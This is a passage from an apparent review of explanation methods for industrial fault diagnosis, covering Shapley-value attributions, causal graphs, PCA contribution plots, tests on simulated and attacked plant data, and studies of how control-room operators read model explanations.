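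*ConceptCF* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) changes features of a signal that a person can name, such as its overall scale or the strength of its slow and fast oscillations. For the cooled reactor, an explanation might be "the model would report normal operation if the valve's slow oscillation were half as large". This would be easier to check than a list of altered readings, and it might lead an engineer to suspect a sticking valve. But it still describes a symptom, which nobody can adjust directly.

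Much of the work on machinery uses counterfactuals to help model developers rather than to explain diagnoses. The survey in *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities Using PR-GAN* (2026) includes studies that use them to train classifiers from few labelled examples, or to recognise combinations of faults that are missing from the training data.

*Navigating Time's Possibilities* (2026) comes closest to addressing an operator's decision. It uses real data on vacuum breaks in a food plant's deodorizer, which can spoil the product. Its program searches for possible futures that reach a desired forecast and remain consistent with the plant's history. If the search covers valve positions and setpoints, the result could be a plan instead of a description. But a plan can be consistent with past data and still be wrong. In the records of the cooled reactor, a wide-open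 valve goes with a hot reactor because the controller opens the valve in response to heat. A search based only on this pattern could recommend closing the valve to cool the reactor, which would make it hotter.

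## The case for building causes into the diagnosis

Plant records can show that a reactor was hot while its cooling valve was open, but not which led to the other. Advocates of causal methods want to give the software this causal information so that an explanation can trace a fault from the first disturbance to the alarm. They usually start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects.

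Developers add causal knowledge at different points. Some build known fault paths into a neural network, some use SHAP to choose variables and then infer a graph from data, and some compute the Shapley values on a causal graph.

### A network wired along fault paths

In *Interpretable Propagation Path Neural Network for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Nguyen and Chioua (2024) built a classifier with a separate graph of each fault's propagation path. The first layer scans each variable separately for patterns over time, such as a falling slope. The next layers pass these signals along the arrows of each fault's path, and the last layer computes each fault's probability from only the variables on its path. For fault 6, the loss of feed A, the path starts at the feed's flow and valve and continues to the gas compositions, the reactor and the compressor.

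Nguyen and Chioua found published paths for eight of the Tennessee Eastman faults. The network correctly classified 92.9% of the test samples for these faults. A network with one graph of the whole plant reached 95.5%, and two networks without graphs reached 91.4% and 87.7%. The test set had only two runs of each fault, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Nguyen and Chioua accept some loss of accuracy in return for a decision that an engineer can follow.

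An engineer could easily read too much into the activated path, though. In the example, the network recognised fault 6 after three minutes, and the variables along the fault's path became active in the expected order. But the plant's gas analyses arrive every six minutes with a six-minute delay, so they could not yet have reflected the fault. The gas-analysis variables became active because the graph layers had passed the signal along arrows the developers had drawn. The activations are evidence that the fault began where path 6 begins, but not that it had travelled any further.

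The paths themselves are also uncertain. Earlier studies inferred them from data using methods such as transfer entropy, which measures how much one signal's past helps to predict another. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) found that transfer entropy performed poorly at recovering the Tennessee Eastman links established from process knowledge.

### Causal discovery after SHAP

Causal discovery algorithms infer a causal graph from data. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* used SHAP to choose 10 of the 52 Tennessee Eastman variables. With only these variables, a neural network matched its earlier accuracy of 87.2%. The team then ran five discovery algorithms on the 10 variables and an indicator of whether the plant was faulty.

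The team reports that the graphs "align strikingly" with the SHAP results, especially on the importance of the cooling and stripper variables. Some of this agreement was guaranteed, because the algorithms received only variables that SHAP had already ranked highly. The team's descriptions of the graphs disagree about where a fault starts and what leads to it directly:

| Algorithm | Main links in its graph |
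|---|---|
| PC | The stripper's liquid outflow starts the chain, which reaches the fault through the outlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water |
| FCI | The condenser's cooling-water flow and the stripper's outflow have a two-way link |
| RFCI | The outlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water leads directly to the fault |
| NOTEARS | The reactor's cooling-water flow is the main starting point and leads directly to the fault |
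| LiNGAM | The stripper temperature has the strongest direct effect on the fault |

The arrows into the fault also point the wrong way. In the simulator, someone switches on a fault and the readings change afterwards, so no reading can cause the fault. The team interprets the two-way links as feedback, but in FCI and RFCI such a link normally indicates an unmeasured common cause. An operator who used one of these graphs to locate the fault could start by checking the stripper when the fault was in the reactor's water supply.

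Causal discovery can do better on this plant. *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* (2025) compared the results of several time-series methods with a reference graph of the Tennessee Eastman process. Five methods made only a few errors, two added many false links, and one missed many true links. Without a reference graph, an engineer would not know which kind of result they had.

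### Moving credit from effect to cause

If engineers already know the graph, they can use it in the Shapley calculation. Suppose an operator has put the cooling valve in manual, so the controller no longer moves it. Warmer cooling water then heats the reactor, and the heat raises its pressure:

water temperature → reactor temperature → reactor pressure

Each extra degree in the water normally adds one degree to the reactor, and each extra degree in the reactor adds 10 kPa to the pressure. Today the water is 6 °C above normal, the reactor is 7 °C above normal and the pressure is 80 kPa above normal. A detector uses only the pressure and adds 0.01 to its fault score for each extra kilopascal, so the score has risen by 0.80.

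Marginal Shapley values give the whole 0.80 to pressure, the last effect in the chain, because the detector uses nothing else. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change the value function so that it reflects what would happen in the plant if someone set the known variables to their present values:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

The *do* marks an intervention. Setting the water 6 °C above normal would raise the expected pressure by 60 kPa, so the water alone has a value of 0.60. Setting the reactor temperature gives 0.70, and setting the pressure gives 0.80. Once someone has set the reactor temperature, changing the water adds nothing, because it affects the pressure only through the reactor. Averaging what each variable adds over all six orders gives the causal Shapley values.

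The fix that Kumar and colleagues criticised for needing causal knowledge, which gives up symmetry and counts only the orders that put causes first, comes from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019). The chain has only one such order, and the water gets most of the credit:

| Scores | Water temperature | Reactor temperature | Reactor pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | **0.80** |
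| Causal, all orders | 0.20 | 0.25 | **0.35** |
| Asymmetric, causes first | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The asymmetric scores suit an operator looking for the origin of a fault. The reactor temperature keeps 0.10 for the one degree that the water does not explain, and the pressure keeps 0.10 for its unexplained 10 kPa. The causal scores averaged over all orders rank the pressure first, even with the correct graph.

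Asymmetric scores are more sensitive than causal scores to mistakes in the graph. Heskes and colleagues consider a model whose output is 1 when exactly one of two unrelated inputs is on. Each input gets a score of ¼ when the output is 1. If the developer wrongly lists one input as a cause of the other, the asymmetric scores change to 0 for the supposed cause and ½ for the supposed effect, while the causal scores stay at ¼ each.

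Heskes and colleagues demonstrated their method on bicycle hire. They compared two days at about 13 °C, one in October and one in December. The marginal scores were nearly the same for both days, while the causal scores also attributed part of the prediction to the season. They left the question of whether such explanations meet users' needs to future studies.

### Explaining the abnormal reading itself

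Causal Shapley values still divide up a detector's output. Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, divide up the abnormality of a measurement instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Learn from normal data how each variable depends on its direct causes. Whatever the causes do not explain is the variable's *noise*.
2. Calculate today's noise for each variable. In the chain, it is 6 °C for the water, 1 °C for the reactor temperature and 10 kPa for the pressure.
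3. Measure how unusual the abnormal reading *x* is, for example with the score −log P(X ≥ x).
4. Replace the noise with ordinary random values, one variable at a time, and record how much less likely such an extreme reading becomes. Average over all orders.

The contributions add up to the outlier score. Suppose the noise in the chain follows a bell curve, with standard deviations of 2 °C, 1 °C and 10 kPa. The water then gets about 74% of the score and the other two variables get about 13% each. Ranking the readings by their own abnormality would give the opposite order, because the pressure is 3.3 standard deviations from normal, the reactor temperature 3.1 and the water 3.0. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example with two variables, in which the effect is a stronger outlier than its cause.

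Budhathoki and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random simulated graphs. It ranked the causes they had inserted more accurately than ranking by abnormality did. It got worse as they removed 10%, 20% and then 40% of the arrows, but it never did worse than the simpler ranking. The simulated relationships were all linear, as the method assumed, and the team warns against generalising to cases where that assumption is badly wrong. In a real example, they traced extreme flows in an English river to its tributaries. A river flows one way, which suits the method better than a plant with recycle streams and control loops.

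Some faults change a relationship between variables. Fouling, for example, weakens the effect of coolant flow on reactor temperature. The 2022 method would report this as noise in the reactor temperature. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) extends that method so that it can also attribute a fault to a causal link between variables. "The coolant is removing less heat than it should" would be more useful to an operator than "the reactor temperature is abnormal", although it would not prove that the jacket was fouled.

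### When the graph is incomplete

An unmeasured cause cannot appear in the ranking. If the chain had no sensor for the incoming water, as in fault 4, the water's share of the attribution would go to the reactor temperature. A causal method can then find only the earliest measured effects.

Missing arrows are easier to deal with. The method of Heskes and colleagues needs only a partial order, such as "feed variables before reactor variables". Within a group, the developer states whether the variables influence each other or share a hidden cause. The software package *shapr* (2025) computes both causal and asymmetric values from this kind of input. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that asymmetric values can use even one known cause.

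Engineers can often supply much more. *DMCD* (2026) uses a 33-variable Tennessee Eastman graph that earlier researchers derived from the plant's description. *Root-KGD* (2024) links 51 variables to the plant's five main units, 14 streams and seven substances, and combines these links with fault-contribution scores. Drawing and maintaining such a graph takes work, but a process engineer can spot a wrong arrow more easily than a wrong assumption inside a neural network.

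### Control loops

Budhathoki and colleagues require a graph without cycles. But in the cooled reactor under automatic control, the arrows run from temperature to valve to coolant flow and back to temperature, so the variables can't be ordered with causes before effects.

One way to handle feedback loops is to give each variable a separate node in the graph for each time step. *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, 2026) does this for a simulated batch plant. The controller responds at least one time step later, so the loop becomes a chain in which the current temperature affects the next valve position, which affects a later temperature. The drawback is that the graph becomes large. With 52 variables and 20 time steps, a Shapley calculation has 1,040 players. *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (2024) therefore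 has to approximate the values.

The method in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2025) allows causal loops and does not require a known causal graph. For a linear system, it multiplies the abnormal readings by the inverse of the covariance matrix from normal operation. If the disturbance is strong enough, only the root cause and its direct causes still stand out. The method then removes any variable whose own reading is normal, which leaves the root cause and any of its direct causes that lie on the same loop.

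In the cooled reactor, a valve fault would give a shortlist of the valve and the reactor temperature. Fouling would give the reactor temperature and the coolant flow, and so would warmer water if nobody measured its temperature. A field operator could use the shortlist to find the right equipment, but not to tell fouling from warmer water, which need different responses. The method also assumes that the variables keep affecting each other as they do in normal operation, which is no longer true once the valve is fully open and cannot respond. Schkoda and Janzing's real data came from biology and cloud computing, not from a plant.

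### Learning causes from a controlled plant

Feedback also hides causes from discovery algorithms. Under a perfect temperature controller, the water temperature would not correlate with the reactor temperature, which it affects directly, but would correlate strongly with the valve position, which it affects only through the reactor.

Many causal discovery algorithms, including PC, delete the arrow between two variables that appear independent. They assume *faithfulness*, meaning that causally linked variables are also statistically dependent. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that control systems violate this assumption by working as intended, and concludes that methods that require it cannot be applied to them. More data from normal operation would not help, because better control makes the correlation weaker.

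In Ziletti's benchmark, tighter control likewise moves the slow part of a disturbance from the controlled variable to the valve. All eight methods did worse as this and other difficulties combined. Methods can still recover some of the structure of a controlled process. *Constraint- and Score-Based Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery with Kernels* (2026) tested two methods on a simulated tank with separate control loops for level and acidity. Both methods distinguished the loops, but they rarely or never found some of the causal links.

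Experiments can reveal causal links that don't show up in normal data. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) proves that *hard interventions*, which set a variable regardless of its usual causes, can identify the causal graph under a milder assumption that allows effects to cancel out. In a plant, this could mean putting a valve in manual and moving it, but that would be risky for the Tennessee Eastman reactor, which is unstable without its coolant loop. Engineers can instead take the controllers' connections from the plant's drawings and use causal discovery only for the links that remain uncertain.

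### Unlisted faults and tests on real plants

Nguyen and Chioua's network has to assign every sample to one of its eight faults or to normal operation, so it would give a new fault the wrong path. The method of Budhathoki and colleagues needs no list of faults because it compares each variable with its direct causes, but it assumes that the fault leaves the causal graph unchanged. A leak of cooling water into the reactor would add an arrow to the graph, and the method would probably identify the first measured variable that the leak disturbed as the root cause. An operator could still start searching for the fault from that variable.

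Evidence from real plants is scarce because, as Ziletti notes, few plants release data. The public datasets come from sources including a cryogenic plant at the European Spallation Source, a food-processing line and a lathe. Experts drew the causal graphs for these datasets, and some of the graphs show only the links between subsystems. Tests that use those graphs cannot show whether a method picks the right variable within a subsystem.

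*MATERO-RCA* (Tao, Huang and Xiao, 2026) describes a program that uses a given causal graph to search for the smallest set of root causes that accounts for the active alarms. The program tests each set by changing the recorded signals until the alarm conditions and the relationships between variables look normal again. The paper reports better results than representative earlier methods on simulated and real industrial data.

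The program also distinguishes faults that change the plant from faults that change only a recording. The distinction matters to operators because a broken sensor and an overheating reactor need different responses. But it is clear only for sensors that no controller uses. If the reactor's temperature sensor starts to read too high, the controller opens the valve and cools the reactor, so the sensor fault becomes a process fault.

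## Whether the highest-scoring sensor is the root cause

Few plants have a reliable causal graph, so most operators would see a plain ranking of sensors. The type of ranking engineers have studied longest is the contribution plot, a bar chart that divides a statistical alarm index among the sensors. Contribution plots date from the early 1990s and need no records of past faults. Their arithmetic is simple enough that engineers can work out when a healthy sensor will score higher than a faulty one, and one type of contribution is a Shapley value.

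### Three ways to split an alarm index

The index usually comes from principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns in which a plant's readings normally move together. Engineers first scale each reading so that its normal average is 0 and its normal standard deviation is 1. The model then rebuilds the readings, *x*, from the patterns. The part it cannot rebuild, the residual, equals *Mx*, where *M* is a fixed symmetric matrix. The squared prediction error (SPE) is the squared length of the residual:

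$$\mathrm{SPE}=\|Mx\|^2=x^{\top}Mx$$

The two expressions are equal because applying *M* a second time changes nothing. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, compare three ways of dividing this index:

| Contribution | Formula for sensor *i* | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | (Mx)ᵢ² | The sensor's own squared residual |
| Partial | xᵢ(Mx)ᵢ | The sensor's reading times its residual |
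| Reconstruction-based | (Mx)ᵢ² / Mᵢᵢ | The largest fall in the index that changing this one reading could achieve |

Complete and partial contributions add up to the index, though partial ones can be negative. Reconstruction-based contributions generally do not add up to it.

All three formulas use the sensor's residual, which depends on every other sensor's reading as well as its own. This dependence causes smearing, which tends to be worse between sensors that normally move together.

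### A fault in one sensor

Suppose a plant has three sensors and the residual consists of a single pattern. The sensors' weights in this pattern, called loadings, are 0.8, 0.52 and 0.3, with squares of 0.64, 0.27 and 0.09. Each entry of *M* is the product of two loadings. Sensor 3 breaks and reads 10 standard deviations too high, while the other two stay at their averages. The residual is then 10 × 0.3 = 3 times the loadings, and the index is 9:

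| Contribution | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 (faulty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | **5.76** | 2.43 | 0.81 |
| Reconstruction-based | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Partial | 0 | 0 | **9** |

The complete contributions attribute 91% of the index to healthy sensors and rank the broken one last. A larger fault would not change the ranking, because all the contributions would grow in proportion.

Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, introduced the reconstruction-based version to prevent this kind of error. Their theorem covers a fault of size *f* in sensor *j* alone, with every other reading at its average. The reconstruction-based contribution of the faulty sensor is *Mⱼⱼf*², and that of a healthy sensor *i* is *Mᵢⱼ*²*f*²/*Mᵢᵢ*. The index can never be negative, which implies:

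$$M_{ii}M_{jj}\ge M_{ij}^2$$

Dividing by *Mᵢᵢ* shows that no healthy sensor can outscore the faulty one, but the theorem allows ties. When the residual has only one pattern, as in the example, the scores are always equal, so the chart cannot identify the faulty sensor.

Real readings also vary around their averages, so Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 faults in a system of six sensors driven by three underlying variables. Each fault added between 0 and 5 to the reading of one randomly chosen sensor. The squared prediction error detected 78.4% of the faults. Among those detected, the faulty sensor had the largest complete contribution in 78.3% of cases and the largest reconstruction-based contribution in 90.9%.

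The choice of index mattered even more. Another common index, T², measures how far the normal patterns are from their usual strength. On the same detected faults, complete contributions to T² were right in only 46.8% of cases, and reconstruction-based contributions in 57.6%. With an index that combines both measures, these figures rose to 95.3% and 97.9%. This favours designs like that of Jang and colleagues, who also combined two kinds of distance from normal before computing SHAP scores.

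### Faults in several sensors

The guarantee no longer holds when two sensors fail together. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues simulated single and double sensor faults on a similar six-sensor system, with 3,000 samples for each size of fault. They compared the contributions with a much simpler ranking, based on how far each scaled reading was from its average.

For small single faults, reconstruction-based contributions did best. For large ones, every method except complete contributions reached 100% accuracy. With two faulty sensors, the simple ranking was more accurate overall than any of the contributions. Partial contributions came closest to it, and complete contributions to the squared prediction error never exceeded 7% accuracy. Using two or four patterns in the model instead of the correct three could make the rankings worse.

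Van den Kerkhof and colleagues advise using the multivariate index to detect a fault and the individual readings to locate it, unless engineers can give the model's patterns a physical meaning. The advice makes sense for sensor faults, but the simulation was bound to favour individual readings because it changed only the faulty sensors' readings and left the rest of the plant alone. When cooling fails in a real reactor, healthy sensors correctly report large changes too, and the largest change need not be at the source.

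### Shapley values of the squared prediction error

To compute Shapley values for the index, let an unknown sensor take its average value, 0. The index then splits into terms for single sensors and terms for pairs:

$$x^{\top}Mx=\sum_i M_{ii}x_i^2+2\sum_{i<j}M_{ij}x_ix_j$$

A single-sensor term appears as soon as that sensor is known, so the sensor gets all of it. A pair's term appears only when both sensors are known, so they share it equally. The Shapley value of sensor *i* is therefore:

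$$\phi_i=M_{ii}x_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}x_ix_j=x_i(Mx)_i$$

This is exactly the partial contribution. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, prove the same formula for the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of abnormality in which *M* is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Their proof needs only a symmetric *M*, so it also covers the squared prediction error and T². With 52 sensors, the formula takes one matrix multiplication, while an exact general calculation has to evaluate 4.5 quadrillion sets of sensors.

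KernelSHAP normally averages over stored records instead of using one average state. With enough normal records, this subtracts each sensor's usual partial contribution from its present one. This helps slightly because contributions are uneven even in a healthy plant, and a sensor whose contribution is normally large could otherwise be wrongly suspected. The exact match with partial contributions does not extend to autoencoders, because their error is not quadratic.

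In the example, a single sensor fault gives the clearest of the three results, with Shapley values of 0, 0 and 9. The healthy sensors score zero because their readings are at their averages, and the whole index is attributed to the faulty sensor.

### When the effect outscores the cause

A process fault moves healthy sensors as well. In the same three-sensor plant, suppose the root cause shifts sensor 3 by 2 standard deviations and its effect shifts sensor 1 by 6. The index is (0.3 × 2 + 0.8 × 6)² = 29.16, and the Shapley values are:

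- **Sensor 1 (effect):** 6 × 0.8 × 5.4 = 25.92
- **Sensor 2:** 0
- **Sensor 3 (cause):** 2 × 0.3 × 5.4 = 3.24

Sensor 1, the effect, gets eight times the score of the cause. The calculation is exact, so more computing time would not change the ranking. Complete contributions also rank sensor 1 first, and reconstruction-based contributions again produce a tie.

Such cases may become more common as a fault develops. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026), on locating faults in systems of linked components, suggests that the root cause deviates at the start, while symptoms elsewhere keep growing and may eventually exceed it. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) shows, for a general measure of abnormality, that weak outliers cannot produce strong ones while the relationships between variables remain normal. A jump from 2 standard deviations in one variable to 6 in a variable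 it affects would therefore hint that the link between them has changed, as when fouling weakens the effect of coolant on a reactor. A chart of Shapley values would not show this, because its bars are shares of an index and do not measure how improbable each reading is.

A variable at its average scores zero, however abnormal the rest of the plant is. This is often helpful under automatic control. If the cooling water warms, for example, the controller keeps the reactor temperature steady by opening the valve to increase coolant flow, so the temperature scores almost zero while the valve and the coolant flow score high.

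Treating the highest-scoring sensor as the root cause is harmful when a reactor's temperature sensor reads too high. The controller cools the reactor until the reading returns to the setpoint, so the faulty sensor scores zero and the healthy valve gets a large score because the controller moved it.

### Comparing a reading with the others

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser give a numerical example that could represent five thermometers that normally move together, with a correlation of 0.9 between each pair. They read 0, 1, 2, 2.2 and 2.5 standard deviations above average. Their Shapley values are 0, −5.07, 9.87, 15.26 and 24.84, so the fifth thermometer looks most suspicious.

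But if the whole area has become hotter, the first thermometer is the abnormal one, because its reading should have risen with the others. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser therefore offer a second method, which compares suspect readings with the values predicted from the remaining readings. The scores become 34.89, 7.07, −0.86, 1.28 and 4.88, and the method flags the first two thermometers, neither of which the original method had flagged. An operator can't tell from the numbers which interpretation is right and would have to know whether the area had a reason to heat up.

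In *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, Takeishi (2019) applies the conditional version of Shapley values to the squared prediction error. This version needs to know how the sensors are related, and a principal-component model already contains those relationships, so the method needs no second model.

For example, if two thermometers normally agree almost exactly but one reads 0 and the other 10, the squared prediction error is 50. When averages replace unknown readings, all of that error is attributed to the thermometer reading 10. The conditional version instead estimates the unknown reading from the known one, so either reading alone looks unremarkable. The error appears only when both are known, so about 25 is attributed to each thermometer. This describes the disagreement fairly, but the operator still has to find out which thermometer is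 wrong.

Takeishi tested the method on a table of car specifications, such as weight and fuel economy, by replacing one value at a time with the highest value in the test data. Over 957 trials, the altered specification had the highest Shapley value in 48.4% of cases and the highest raw reconstruction error in 31.6%. It ranked in the top three by Shapley value in 80.1% of cases and by raw error in 60.5%. The raw errors are the same as complete contributions, the weakest of the three types for sensor faults. Takeishi did not compare the method with partial or reconstruction-based contributions, or test it on plant data.

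A conditional score can also make a healthy sensor look faulty. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) report good results for a related approach in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. But Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, identify a problem with judging each sensor's score on its own. Their value function gives a high value to any set of readings that would be improbable in normal operation. They prove that if the sensors are independent, the full Shapley calculation is no better than looking at each reading separately.

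They then simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and disturbed only the second. A test flagged any sensor whose Shapley value exceeded a fixed threshold. As the disturbance grew, the probability of wrongly flagging the first sensor approached one, because its healthy reading became less plausible given the second sensor's faulty one.

The ranking can still be right in this situation. If the healthy sensor is at its average and the disturbance is large, their formulas give the faulty sensor about 2.1 times the healthy one's score. Operators should therefore compare the bars with one another rather than treat every tall bar as a separate fault.

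### Tests on attacks with known targets

Cyberattack data can be used to test these rankings because researchers know which signal was changed. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) collected 156 such manipulations, 67 from two water-system test rigs and 89 from a Tennessee Eastman simulator. In the simulator, they shifted sensors and actuators by 2 to 5 standard deviations.

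When Fung and colleagues used three kinds of neural network as detectors, the signal with the largest prediction error was the manipulated one in only 24% to 39% of detected cases. SHAP ranked the manipulated signal lower on average than the raw errors did, equivalent to about tenth to twelfth on a list of 52 variables, compared with seventh to tenth for the raw errors. But the researchers used SHAP to explain only the prediction for the signal with the largest error, so the result does not show how well SHAP would do if it divided up the whole alarm index.

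The timing of the alarm had a large effect. The networks used the previous 50 time steps as input, so most of that window still showed normal operation if an alarm came almost immediately, and the window no longer included the start of the manipulation if the alarm came 100 steps or more after it. In one attack on a water rig, the change to a chemical sensor was too small to trigger the alarm, which sounded more than 100 seconds later, after the rest of the system had responded.

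SHAP did best when the alarm came 50 to 99 steps after the fault began. For one network, it placed the manipulated signal in the top 7% on average for these alarms, compared with the top 21% or 22% for earlier and later ones. Only about a tenth of detections fell in this period, and an operator would not know when the fault had begun. A process engineer reviewing the records afterwards could choose a better window, and Fung and colleagues see potential in using SHAP this way.

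Mishra and colleagues found an even weaker result for KernelSHAP on one of the water rigs, which has 51 sensors and actuators. The three signals it ranked highest included 5.5% of the attacked signals on average, slightly less than the 5.9% expected from choosing three at random. By the earlier calculation of search time, this list would not help an operator. The detector took 50 readings from each signal, or 2,550 inputs in total, so KernelSHAP's sampling error may explain part of the failure.

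Their own method found 53.7%. It selects three past periods of normal operation that resemble the present one, replaces one signal's recent history with its history from those periods, and measures how far the anomaly score falls. This measures only what a signal adds when all the others are already known, so it is not a full Shapley value. The gain seems to come mainly from a better comparison with normal operation.

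The time-series version of Shapley values in *ShaTS* (2025) did much better than KernelSHAP on this rig, finding 39.3% in the same comparison. When attackers targeted a pump, both ShaTS and ordinary SHAP ranked it first, but ShaTS gave it 82.1% of the attribution and SHAP only 11.6%. When they targeted a valve in the fifth stage of the plant, ShaTS ranked a fifth-stage sensor highest, while SHAP ranked a first-stage sensor highest and would have sent an operator to the wrong end of the process.

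Mishra and colleagues also applied their method to data from a working blast furnace with over 100 sensors. They report that it consistently identified the sensors behind both inserted anomalies and past anomalies that experts had labelled, but the furnace data are confidential. An inserted anomaly, like many cyberattacks, starts in a recorded signal, whereas most plant faults start in equipment, often at a point that no sensor measures.

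### Fault by fault on the Tennessee Eastman process

Gravanis and colleagues come closer to ordinary plant faults. They applied SHAP and integrated gradients to a neural network that classifies the Tennessee Eastman faults, and averaged the scores over the first 100 samples after each fault began. The two methods agreed on the most important variables for most faults:

| Fault | Where it begins | Highest SHAP scores | Highest integrated-gradients scores |
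|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Supply of feed A | Feed A valve | Feed A valve |
| 7 | Supply pressure of feed C | Valve on the mixed feed stream | Valve on the mixed feed stream |
| 11 | Inlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water | Reactor temperature, then cooling-water flow | Cooling-water flow, then reactor temperature |
| 8 | Composition of the mixed feed stream | Compressor work, then outlet temperature of the separator's cooling water | Outlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water, then its flow |

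For faults 6 and 7, the top variable is the controller's response to the failure, but it is still a good guide because the controller's valve is on the pipe that has lost its supply. The result for fault 11 is also useful because both methods lead to the reactor's cooling system, although no variable measures the temperature of the incoming water.

The same few variables score highest for reactor faults in general, so the scores can help an operator trace a fault to the reactor but cannot show whether the cause is warmer cooling water or a sticking valve.

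SHAP and integrated gradients gave different rankings for faults 8, 12, 18 and 20. Gravanis and colleagues conclude that SHAP seemed more informative for faults 8, 12 and 18, the last two of which affect the condenser. The cause of fault 20 is undisclosed, so nobody can judge which method's ranking is closer to the true cause.

They explain this judgement in detail only for fault 8, where the two variables that SHAP ranked highest had moved further from normal than the two that integrated gradients ranked highest. They argue that deviations should be larger near the root cause because the control system absorbs them further away. But how much a controller absorbs does not depend on distance from the root cause, and a large deviation can be a response to the fault, as in the loss of feed A.

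The individual scores for fault 8 give further reason for doubt. The plant has no analyser on the disturbed stream, but it analyses the reactor feed, which that stream joins. The SHAP scores for the three affected components there were close to zero, between −0.27 and 0.09 after normalisation, compared with 5.04 for compressor work. The analyser's delay may partly explain this. The disturbed stream enters the plant at the stripper, and the stripper temperature had the second-largest SHAP score by magnitude, −3.19. A chart of the highest positive scores would omit it because it is negative.

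The classifier recognised fault 8 with 99% accuracy, so poor classification does not explain these scores. Compressor work may be very useful for distinguishing fault 8 from other faults but still be a poor place to start looking for a change in the feed.

### Faults that suit the scores

The scores work best when the fault begins in a measured signal and the rest of the plant does not react to it. For the cooled reactor, with a detector that uses normal operation as its baseline, the likely results are:

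| Fault | Likely top score | Value to an operator |
|---|---|---|
| An outlet analyser that no controller uses reads too high | The analyser | Marks the root cause |
| The cooling water becomes warmer, or the jacket fouls | Cooling-valve position or coolant flow | Marks the right equipment, but does not separate the causes |
| The temperature sensor used by the controller reads too high | Cooling-valve position or coolant flow | Marks the right control loop, but clears the faulty sensor |
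| The feed composition changes | The cooling system, or equipment downstream | May send the operator to the wrong place |

The middle two rows would look alike on the chart, and the reactor temperature reading would be at its setpoint in both. An operator could tell them apart with a second thermometer outside the control loop. It would read normal if the water had become warmer, and low if the controller was using a faulty sensor.

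## Whether operators and engineers understand the scores and act better with them

A chart that points to the right equipment saves time only if people read it correctly. Two EXPLAIN Project studies with real operators seem to disagree about whether they do. Most operators at a copper mine and a pulp mill could not at first understand a display showing how much weight a model gave each sensor. Operators at a German power plant rated a similar display above every other explanation they saw. Neither study used Shapley values or measured whether operators diagnosed faults faster or more accurately. The available performance tests involved student volunteers, factory inspectors, radiologists and a semiconductor manufacturer.

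### Forecasts at a copper mine and a pulp mill

Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested a forecasting dashboard with fourteen control-room operators. Eight ran copper flotation, in which air bubbles lift copper minerals out of ground ore, and saw forecasts of copper recovery. The other six ran a pulp digester and saw forecasts of the pulp's kappa value. A matrix showed each sensor's importance to the forecast, measured by weights that the neural network computes as part of each forecast.

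Most operators did not understand the matrix at first. Those who knew less about AI often assumed that an important sensor measured something that would cause the forecast value to change. Operators normally think about a plant this way, so some at the pulp mill were puzzled that kappa was important for forecasting kappa. The recent value of a slowly changing quantity is often a good guide to its next value, but it gives an operator nothing to adjust. Operators also did not see why the flotation model used inputs such as the day of the month.

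The model could only forecast, but most participants at both sites thought it adjusted the important variables on its own to improve the results. A few thought it could change the process directly, for example by adding reagents. These were natural assumptions because their plants already had automatic functions that calculate and apply doses. Zhang and colleagues warn that such beliefs could make operators passive, leaving a problem uncorrected because they expect the software to fix it.

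The matrix still helped operators choose which sensors to examine first, and they then explored those sensors' readings. This is roughly the use that defenders of attribution scores expect, although some operators disagreed with the model's choice of sensors.

*Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more demanding test from the same evaluation. Facilitators covered the forecast, left the explanations visible, and asked each operator to predict what the model had forecast. Only two of seven pulp operators and two of six flotation operators used the importance scores or related displays. The rest looked at the sensors they normally rely on and predicted the process themselves. These counts are approximate because they do not match the stated sample of six and eight.

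The test therefore shows that most operators did not use the explanations, but it does not show how well they could have used them. Brorsson and colleagues point out that an operator who predicts the process well may also match the forecast by chance. They recommend that future tests balance correct and incorrect forecasts, so that operators cannot match them through knowledge of the plant alone. They also gave operators a questionnaire with a five-point scale, but report no scores from it.

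All eight flotation operators struggled to find the information they needed during this test. Follow-up questions showed that the dashboard left out sensors they normally used, so a better explanation of the importance scores would not have solved the problem.

### Anomalies at the Boxberg power plant

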